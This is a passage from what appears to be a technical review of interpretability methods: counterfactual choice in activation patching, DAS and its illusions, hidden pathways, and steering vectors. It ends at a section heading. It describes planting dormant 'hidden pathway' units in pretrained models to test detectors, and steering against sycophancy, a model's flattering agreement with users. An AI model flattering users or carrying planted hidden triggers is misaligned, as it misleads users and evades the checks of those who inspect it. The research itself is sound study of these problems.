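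The rank correlations for GPT-2 small fit this explanation in part.

| Task | Change in the counterfactual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The names swap | 0.919 |
| Completing a range of years | The last two digits of the first year become "01" | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

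Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the low correlations to counterfactuals that differ more from the clean prompt. That seems right for the two indirect-object rows, but less so for the year task, which changes only two digits, hardly more text than the agreement task. The bound depends on distances between activations, which a small edit to the prompt can change greatly. It also depends on curvature, which nobody can judge by reading the prompts. Correlations are even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. It therefore seems safer to measure both directions than to assume they will agree because the prompts are worded similarly.

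Researchers are unlikely to notice this problem in the benchmark networks compiled with Tracr. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. As a result, the effects of a component and its bypass usually add up, whichever prompts the researcher compares.

### Moving the letter or moving the answer

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and find that option's letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses two counterfactuals to study these steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One question reads "This object is white. What color is this object?", followed by four lettered colours. Suppose white is the first option, labelled A. The first counterfactual gives the options new letters but keeps the colours in order, so white is still first but might be labelled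 C. The second keeps the letters in order but moves the colours, so white might be third.

The paper says that a counterfactual "essentially defines the task". When the counterfactual prompt uses new letters, the correct option has the same position in both prompts. Patching between them can show how the model finds the letter, but not where it stores the correct option's position. When the counterfactual moves the colours, both the position and the letter change.

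This matters for the paper's main conclusion, that models first select an option and only later convert it into a letter. The best evidence for this conclusion comes from probes. At the line break after the last option, a probe could identify the right option's position even after the letters had changed, but not the new letter. Just before the answer, the reverse was true.

Patching supports the first step less well. Replacing the part of the activation that this probe reads had almost no effect until the last token before the answer. The two-step account predicts this at the earlier line break when the counterfactual prompt has new letters, because the position stored there is the same in both runs. The position differs when the colours are moved, so the lack of an effect in that case suggests that the model doesn't rely on this representation at the line break alone.

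Another experiment patched the line breaks after individual options, using a direction from a probe that predicts whether an option is correct. The researchers also had to decide which positions in the two prompts correspond. They could copy the activation after "white" to the line break after the option with the same colour or the one with the same letter. The table shows the share of the clean answer's logit that patching restored in Llama.

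| What the patch replaces | Options matched by | New letters | Moved colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction only | Colour | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Probe direction only | Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Whole activation | Colour | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Whole activation | Letter | 0.94 | 0.18 |

The paper infers from the first two rows that the correctness signal is tied to the letter. But matching by colour copies the signal from one correct option to another. The two values should be nearly the same, so the patch should change little and score near zero wherever the model keeps the signal. Matching by letter copies "correct" to an option that is wrong in the counterfactual prompt, which pushes the model towards that option's letter.

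In the last row, the two counterfactuals lead to opposite conclusions about Llama. Patching the whole activation restores nearly everything with new letters but very little with moved colours. Qwen shows no such drop (0.72 and 0.91), so the result depends on the model as well as the counterfactual.

### Heads that cause an answer and heads that represent a concept

A counterfactual can also hold constant something that the researcher wants to generalise over. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied prompts that illustrate a relation with a few examples ("hot → cold, big → small") and ask the model to continue. Their counterfactual replaced the first word of each example with an unrelated one ("house → cold, eagle → small"), which removes the relation but keeps the format. They ranked the attention heads by how much denoising each one raised the probability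 of the right answer, averaged over seven relations and three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

They also ranked the heads without patching. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts, then checked whether the outputs were more similar when the prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. A head that represents "antonym" in general should score well.

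The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any of the four models, and at most four of their top 20. In Llama 3.1 8B, they shared 28 of their top 100 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance, so the rankings weren't completely unrelated.

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that patching selected. For the same relation, the function vector from open questions was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, adding the multiple-choice vector for antonyms to an open question mainly made the model more likely to write an opening bracket. Concept vectors, which sum the outputs of the heads selected by the other ranking, were much more similar across formats.

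Because the clean and counterfactual antonym prompts share a format, a head whose output works only in that format can have as large a patching effect as one that represents the relation in general. A large effect on these prompts is therefore not evidence that a head represents the concept "antonym".

To test whether this explains the difference between the rankings, Opiełka and colleagues also patched activations from one format into runs on another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top five heads still included some of the original patching heads and none of the concept heads. The rankings for multiple-choice runs mean little, because the largest effect there was only 0.01 to 0.02 in probability, compared with 0.12 to 0.41 in the other combinations.

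The concept heads may still be useful, either by detecting the relation for other heads to use or, as Opiełka and colleagues suggest, as a backup. Denoising one head at a time could miss either role if the head has an effect only together with others.

### When the average hides the template

Averaging patching effects over many pairs of prompts can hide that a component matters for only some of them. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature that seemed important for the indirect-object task as a whole but was involved only in sentences where the repeated name comes first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

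Other researchers have found differences between templates too. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small handles the two name orders in subtly different ways, although the paper's SAE circuits mostly agree with the circuit of heads. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) and found that the circuits form clusters. The clusters depend on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on small differences in wording in Pythia-160M.

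Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report the strongest version of this result in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, using a fast gradient-based method in place of exact patching. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits sharing many connections within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues argue that averaging over templates assumes a single circuit that doesn't exist. They also doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

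However, different components don't necessarily mean a different mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that discovery methods can return circuits with different structures that carry out the same computation. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of making counterfactuals for ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, and concluded that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism. One test measured how faithful the circuit found with one counterfactual was under the others. A similar test across templates would be better evidence for separate mechanisms than a lack of shared connections.

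*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that existing circuit-discovery methods can merge two mechanisms into one circuit when a dataset contains examples of both. It therefore proposes grouping the examples by how the model seems to process them, then searching for a circuit separately for each group.

### Choosing and reporting counterfactuals

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt during exploration, which help narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a broad set of prompts that varies every property the circuit supposedly handles. For the indirect-object task, a reasonable minimum would be swapped names, three unrelated names and both name orders. Zhang and Nanda's results suggest also varying which names are replaced.

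Patching results are most useful if researchers report them separately for each counterfactual and template before averaging. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that varies with the sampled prompts and perturbations, and notes that researchers seldom report its uncertainty. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* recommends reporting the variance with the mean. It also warns against dropping prompts until the variance looks small, since that can amount to selecting data to fit the conclusion.

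*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes MIB, a benchmark that assigns every input a fixed counterfactual so that scores are comparable across methods. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a high score is evidence only about the contrasts between its inputs and their assigned counterfactuals.

No counterfactual is neutral, so a sceptic might conclude that patching results are arbitrary. Replacing an activation with zeros or an average doesn't avoid the problem, because it compares the normal run with one in which the component has an output that perhaps no prompt would produce. Franco and colleagues' method comes closer to avoiding it, since it needs only one run on one prompt. But it explains why a head attends to a word by subtracting earlier components' contributions until the attention falls below a threshold, so it still compares the run with a case in which those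 contributions are absent.

Patching results still aren't arbitrary without a neutral counterfactual, because each counterfactual tests a different question. Swapping the names tests why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" and not "John", and the induction heads explain little of that. They explain much more of why the model answers "Mary" here but not in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol. It is therefore a mistake to report that a head is, or isn't, important for indirect objects without stating the comparison.

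## Interventions that produce the right answer by an unnatural route

Even with a suitable counterfactual prompt, a patch can produce the predicted answer through computation that the model never performs on ordinary text. The best-documented cases involve patches that replace only the part of an activation that a training procedure has selected.

### Swapping some coordinates and keeping the rest

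The experiments on GPT-2's attention heads replaced a head's whole output, which is too coarse if a component carries several pieces of information at once. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one or more chosen directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds these directions by training.

DAS starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. Suppose a network receives four items and must answer "same" if the statements "the first two items are equal" and "the last two items are equal" are both true or both false, and "different" otherwise. One possible algorithm determines whether the first pair is equal, stores the result, and then compares it with the result for the second pair. To find where the network might store the first result, a researcher takes a target input in which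 both pairs are equal and a source input in which the first pair is not. If the network uses this algorithm, copying the stored result from source to target should change the answer from "same" to "different".

Training repeats four steps over many such pairs.

1. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation by a matrix $W$, usually a rotation. This changes the coordinates without losing any information.
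2. Overwrite the first few coordinates of the target's activation with the source's.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation from the mixed activation.
4. Compare the output with the one the algorithm predicts, and adjust $W$ to make the predicted output more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the mixed activation as

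$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,W h + D\,W h'\big],$$

where $h$ is the target's activation, $h'$ is the source's, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere. If $W$ is a rotation and only one coordinate changes hands, this becomes $h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$, where $v$ is the first row of $W$. Researchers make the same replacement along a probe's direction, but a probe's direction comes from predicting a label, and a DAS direction comes from changing the output.

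The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on new inputs after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A high score shows that swapping some direction can produce the right answers, but it does not establish whether the network uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

The mixed activation combines coordinates from two real activations, but it need not resemble any real activation itself. Grant and colleagues prove this for activations that fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take a source at $c + (r, 0)$ and a target at $c + (0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. Keeping the source's first coordinate and the target's second gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

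$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2},$$

or about 41% more than the radius. Choosing other axes doesn't help, because a disc looks the same from every angle. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every mixture of its own points, so for any other convex shape some swaps will end up outside.

Real models show similar shifts. In Llama-based models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with ones altered by adding a mean difference, by sparse-autoencoder reconstruction or by DAS. In each case the altered activations lay further from the natural ones than two natural samples lay from each other. They point out that the effect depends on what later layers do with the difference, so the shift alone does not make the methods or their results wrong.

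### An ignored part and a dormant part

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way a patch can mislead. Patching along a direction changes the output as intended only if the two prompts' activations differ along that direction and a change along it can affect the output. A direction that the model uses to carry the relevant information meets both conditions, but so does the sum of two directions that each meet only one. Activations vary along the first, called disconnected, but changes along it don't affect the output. The second, called dormant, could affect the output, but activations hardly vary along it.

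Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second has a large weight but is zero on every real input. Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units. This gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would have given the same output, but this patch leaves the third unit at 1. The change in output comes entirely from the second unit, which now has a value it never takes on a real input.

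Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-Inhibition heads, which signal the position of the name to avoid, and the Name Movers, which use that signal. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the rest of the model.

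They trained one DAS direction on this MLP's neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8, then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and the wrong name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average after the patch.

| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
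|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction no longer looks important once the part that doesn't affect the rest of the model is removed. Replacing the MLP's whole activation even makes the right answer slightly more likely. The residual-stream direction loses little of its effect in the corresponding test, which removes the part that the three main Name Movers don't use to compute their attention. Makelov and colleagues also calculated, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts these heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the residual-stream direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions in this space.

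When the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect the same thing in most MLPs that lie between two components where one sends a signal to the other through the residual stream. An MLP can usually write in any direction of the stream, so some pattern of its neurons would have the same effect as the signal, even if that pattern never occurs. The MLP also reads the stream, so its neurons vary with the signal, including along directions that its output matrix ignores. DAS only has to combine that pattern with one of these ignored directions. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, through which everything at a given position must pass, and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

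ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a stored fact by making a small edit to one MLP's output matrix. Later work found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, and the same mechanism may explain why. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction of the MLP's activations. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the effect almost vanished. An edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer had stored the tower's location.

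### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, agree that such directions will be common but object to calling the method's findings illusions. They argue that these cases show how activations are arranged and may reveal causal structure worth studying.

Their main technical argument concerns the test that removes a direction's disconnected part. Ordinary inputs cause variation in many directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the correct direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing its disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 with only this remainder raises the output to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the direction that carries the signal.

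This number depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a vector of length one, and the remainder is shorter. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their point, but a rescaled remainder gives exactly 5. The illusory direction then gives 5 as well, because the output depends on the hidden units only through $2h_2 + h_3$ and the remainder of any direction therefore points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction gets. The test can't identify the correct direction in this network with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP's output has 768 dimensions and different directions leave different remainders.

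Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that which direction counts as illusory in the toy network depends on the choice of coordinates. The hidden layer's coordinates can be rotated so that the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the other two become a disconnected and a dormant direction. The original coordinates are not mathematically preferable to the rotated ones. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the outputs of attention heads, so calling the MLP direction illusory assumes that heads and MLPs are the right units for an explanation. Someone who rejects this assumption could say that the MLP contains two real signals about name order that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because near-perfect cancellation would have to be common and because the direction exists even with random weights.

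Wu and colleagues also question whether the GPT-2 result would have misled anyone. The patch along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They read 4.2% as a failure to find any structure and note that a large relative change in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the same answer. But GPT-2 starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, so the patch's 46.7% reduction is not trivial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, and three components with an effect this size would reliably change the answer.

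The objection is stronger for the experiments on facts, where Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can succeed just by learning to output the source's answer, so its success doesn't show how the model recalls facts. Their indirect-object experiment avoids this problem because they tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

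The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than their wording suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, and they concluded that MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position. Neither group thinks that this MLP transmits the name order in ordinary runs. They disagree about whether DAS, scored by accuracy, would have suggested that it does.

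### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS normally restricts $W$ to rotations, which cannot isolate a variable that the model encodes in a curved way. More flexible maps could, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that DAS results become meaningless if the map is unrestricted. For any algorithm and any network that meet the following five conditions, some invertible map makes every swap produce the output that the algorithm predicts.

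- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are mild for language models. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights. The conditions also suggest why the theorem is true. If each input produces a distinct activation, an unrestricted map can in effect identify the inputs used in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that leads to that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher meant to attribute to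 the network.

The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect-object sentences, using a simple algorithm that stores which of the two names is repeated. With a reversible neural network as the map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot identify indirect objects. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only late in training, roughly tracking the model's own performance.

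Non-linear maps also removed a difference between layers that linear maps had shown. In a small network trained on the four-item equality task, linear maps found the stored comparison easily in the first two layers but much less well in the third. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer contains the comparison in usable form, but that would be true only of linear encodings.

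The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. In the equality task, accuracy stayed around 50% for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item, even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity. So a flexible map doesn't fit everything in practice, but its accuracy is hard to interpret without the random-weights baseline that researchers also use for probes.

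Restricting the map to rotations makes a high score informative only to the extent that the model encodes the variable linearly. The restriction also doesn't exclude the directions Makelov and colleagues found, which all came from linear searches.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Patched activations so often fall outside the natural range that rejecting every such case would rule out most interventions. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones by their effect on later computation.

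The simplest harmless case is a change $\delta$ that the next weight matrix maps to zero, so that $W_{\text{next}}(h + \delta) = W_{\text{next}}h$. The activation may look unlike any natural one, but everything after the matrix is unchanged. A change can also be harmless if later computation depends only on the sign of some coordinate. A patch might then pair two values that never occur together in real activations and still produce the same output as a natural pair.

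A harmful departure activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. They construct one with three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the sum of $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ is positive. Natural activations for class A are $(1,0,1,0)$, which activates $u_1$, and $(0,1,1,0)$, which activates $u_2$. Those for class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, which activate none of the units. The mean difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first class B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the answer changes to "A". But the only active unit is $u_3$, which no natural input activates. Someone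 who saw only the output would think that the vector had activated the units the network normally uses to recognise class A.

Grant and colleagues confirm the diagnosis by moving the altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations, which changes the answer back. But this check is too strict, because the network doesn't classify that point, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, as "A" even though it is the average of the two natural activations. Adding the mean difference to the other class B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$, which produces "A" through $u_1$, an ordinary class A unit, and the same check would reverse that answer too.

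A departure can also have no visible effect in the tests but change behaviour elsewhere. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a number that represents the context. After the intervention, the network gives the intended answer when this number is below 0.75 but switches to a third class, "C", above that. Without the intervention, it would switch only above 1. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context.

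Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. A hidden pathway matters if the claim is that the model normally uses a direction, but not if the claim is only that the direction can control the output.

Grant and colleagues partly address this problem by adding a term to the training objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They acknowledge that hidden pathways may still be active when the distance is smaller, and that they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

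### Planting false routes on purpose

Methods for detecting successful patches that worked for the wrong reason are hard to evaluate, because in an ordinary model nobody knows which patches those are. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by building hidden pathways into four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream across two tasks. In one, the model had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

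Each planted unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly larger than the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts, and the model answers them as before. An intervention that pushes $u \cdot x$ above $b$ turns the unit on, which typically pushes the model towards one of the answers. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off and repeat the intervention. If a successful intervention fails without the pathways, it is a wrong-mechanism success.

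The experiment had four versions, each with 24 units planted at a time. In the "silent" version, the units are new. In the "hijack" version, they drive one existing neuron, and in the "distributed" version, they drive 64. In these three versions, at least one unit becomes active outside its natural range. The "in-range" version spreads the effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so only their combination is unnatural.

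Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-mechanism successes can be detected by how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. They measured its distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through its neighbours. On the gender task, these measures separated wrong-mechanism from genuine successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations. The measures did better than chance when failed interventions were included, so they do respond to hidden pathways, but not when only successes are compared, which is what matters for interpreting them.

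Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. If so, the scores partly reflect how strong Liu and Chen made the planted pathways. Reversing the measure, so that small distances count as suspicious, wouldn't give a reliable detector either, because the AUROC for verb agreement in the Pythia models was between 0.47 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

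For their own test, they first record the activation range of each MLP neuron in the layers after the intervention, using natural prompts that lead to the same answer and leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. They then repeat the intervention while holding each of these neurons within its range, and measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears. A large loss means the answer depended on activity outside the natural range.

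For the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, this test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen acknowledge that this is less impressive than it sounds, because a silent unit's natural range is zero, so holding it within that range switches it off, which is nearly how they defined a wrong-mechanism success. The in-range pathways are a fairer check, and the AUROC for them was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving each layer's activation to a surface fitted through nearby natural activations before applying the limits raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb agreement task, but it was still only 0.48 on Qwen's gender task.

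### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. The table shows how often, when DAS succeeded, the pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer. Each range covers the silent, hijack and distributed versions.

| Model | Gender | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
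| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

High interchange accuracy on the gender task would have been almost no evidence of how these models normally choose a pronoun, because the training objective rewards the right output by whatever route is easiest. In GPT-2, the model's own signal for verb agreement is strong, and DAS mostly used it. On the gender task, DAS relied much less on in-range pathways, which accounted for 6–25% of its successes.

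Liu and Chen designed half of the units so that they could be reached by moving too far along natural directions, and made them strong enough to change an answer. The shares therefore show what DAS does when shortcuts are available, but not how often ordinary models contain shortcuts.

An experiment on GPT-2 added a penalty for later MLP activity that departs from natural patterns. On the gender task, the share of DAS successes that depended on the pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective for restricted DAS, which has to succeed without the genuine signal because it cannot use the main directions in which activations vary or the direction that DAS finds in the unmodified model. Restricted DAS succeeded less often on the gender task with the penalty, but at least 92% of its remaining successes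 still depended on visible pathways.

### How common the problem is in unmodified models

To look for natural hidden pathways, Liu and Chen applied their test to the same four models with nothing planted. They flagged a success if activity outside the natural range supplied more than the model's typical preference for an answer. They flagged at most 0.8% of successes in each model for whole-activation patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS.

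Restricted DAS gave a different result in one model. For the larger models, the table shows results from a search that had to avoid only the single main direction of variation and the usual DAS direction.

| Model | Task | Successes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 780 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Verb agreement | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Indirect object | 611 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 71 | 10 |
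| Qwen2.5-7B | Verb agreement | 154 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Indirect object | 206 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues argue that an unexpected direction can be part of the model's real signal, and the Pythia results fit this view. Restricted DAS succeeded on 24–33% of attempts in Pythia with no sign of a hidden pathway, probably because the signal extends over more directions than the search excluded.

In Qwen, the search succeeded on only 6% of attempts at verb agreement, and Liu and Chen flagged about 30% of those successes. All the flagged cases come from the last token after layer 20, where whole-activation patches produced none and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. The neurons involved are also active on natural prompts, but the intervention drove them beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without planted pathways. Holding neurons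 within their usual ranges can also cause later layers to compensate, which may exaggerate how much an answer depended on the unusual activity.

The low figures are evidence only against hidden pathways that the test can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, it flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the three visible versions but at most 2.6% for the in-range version. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

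The check also does not settle how common the cases described by Makelov and colleagues are. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect few illusions, and did not search inside individual MLPs, where they expect many. The evidence so far therefore supports more confidence in ordinary residual-stream patches than in directions found by searching inside a single MLP or by searching after excluding the main signal.

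## What a successful steering vector shows

Steering vectors can have striking effects, such as stopping a chatbot from flattering its users. But many different vectors can change the same behaviour, so it is harder to say what a successful one shows about the model.

### Building and applying the vector

Most experiments in this section use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a dataset about impatience. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, as options A and B. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient option, and the other with the letter of the patient one. Braun ran both copies through Llama-2-7B-Chat and saved the residual stream after layer 13 at the answer letter. The steering vector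 is the average difference over $n$ such pairs,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-),$$

where $x_i^+$ is the copy whose answer shows the behaviour. Braun used 250 pairs for each behaviour. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to a single question. It does not cancel anything else that the positive answers have in common, such as always starting with the same word.

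The researcher then adds $\alpha v$ at the same layer for every new token, which requires choosing a layer and a strength $\alpha$. Raj did this for seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (*How Far Can You Steer?*, 2026). Raj first tried every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tested nine strengths in the nine layers around the best one. The best layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

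Stronger steering isn't always more effective. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. The average effect peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the text became steadily less coherent. Raj therefore picked the most effective strength that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. With a limit of three percentage points, steering still lowered accuracy by 10 points on average on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the three benchmarks.

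### What a shift in behaviour supports

If the behaviour changes, the researcher has shown that adding this vector, at this layer and strength, shifts this measure on prompts like the ones tested. Researchers often also claim that the model represents the concept along $v$, or that it normally uses $v$ to produce the behaviour. Steering doesn't test how activations vary on ordinary text, as the first claim requires, or how that variation affects the output, as the second requires, because the researcher adds the change to the activations. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit network, adding a mean difference gave the intended answer through a unit that no natural input activates.

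A steering vector can be named after the wrong behaviour. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested vectors meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. The test used two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who has the fact right and one from a user who has it wrong. Two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, were each measured on two scores, giving four cases. In all four, the vector made the correct answer more likely when the user was wrong. In three, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right. Luo and colleagues read this as a sign of general opposition to the user. One possible reason is that the non-sycophantic answers in their contrasting pairs always began with "No" and the sycophantic ones with "Yes".

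In the fourth case, one of the scores for Qwen, the result depends on the measure. The vector raised the score of correct answers to mistaken users, but the share of questions Qwen got right fell slightly, from 79.7% to 78.1%. When three people rated free-form answers, they found that steering raised the rate of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and by less than 2 in Qwen.

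Raj also compared multiple-choice results with free text, which another language model rated from 0 to 4. Sycophancy ratings changed as expected, averaging 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Average hallucination ratings rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The same vectors had moved multiple-choice answers about hallucination in the intended directions, so those answers were a poor guide to how steering affected free text.

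### Variation across prompts

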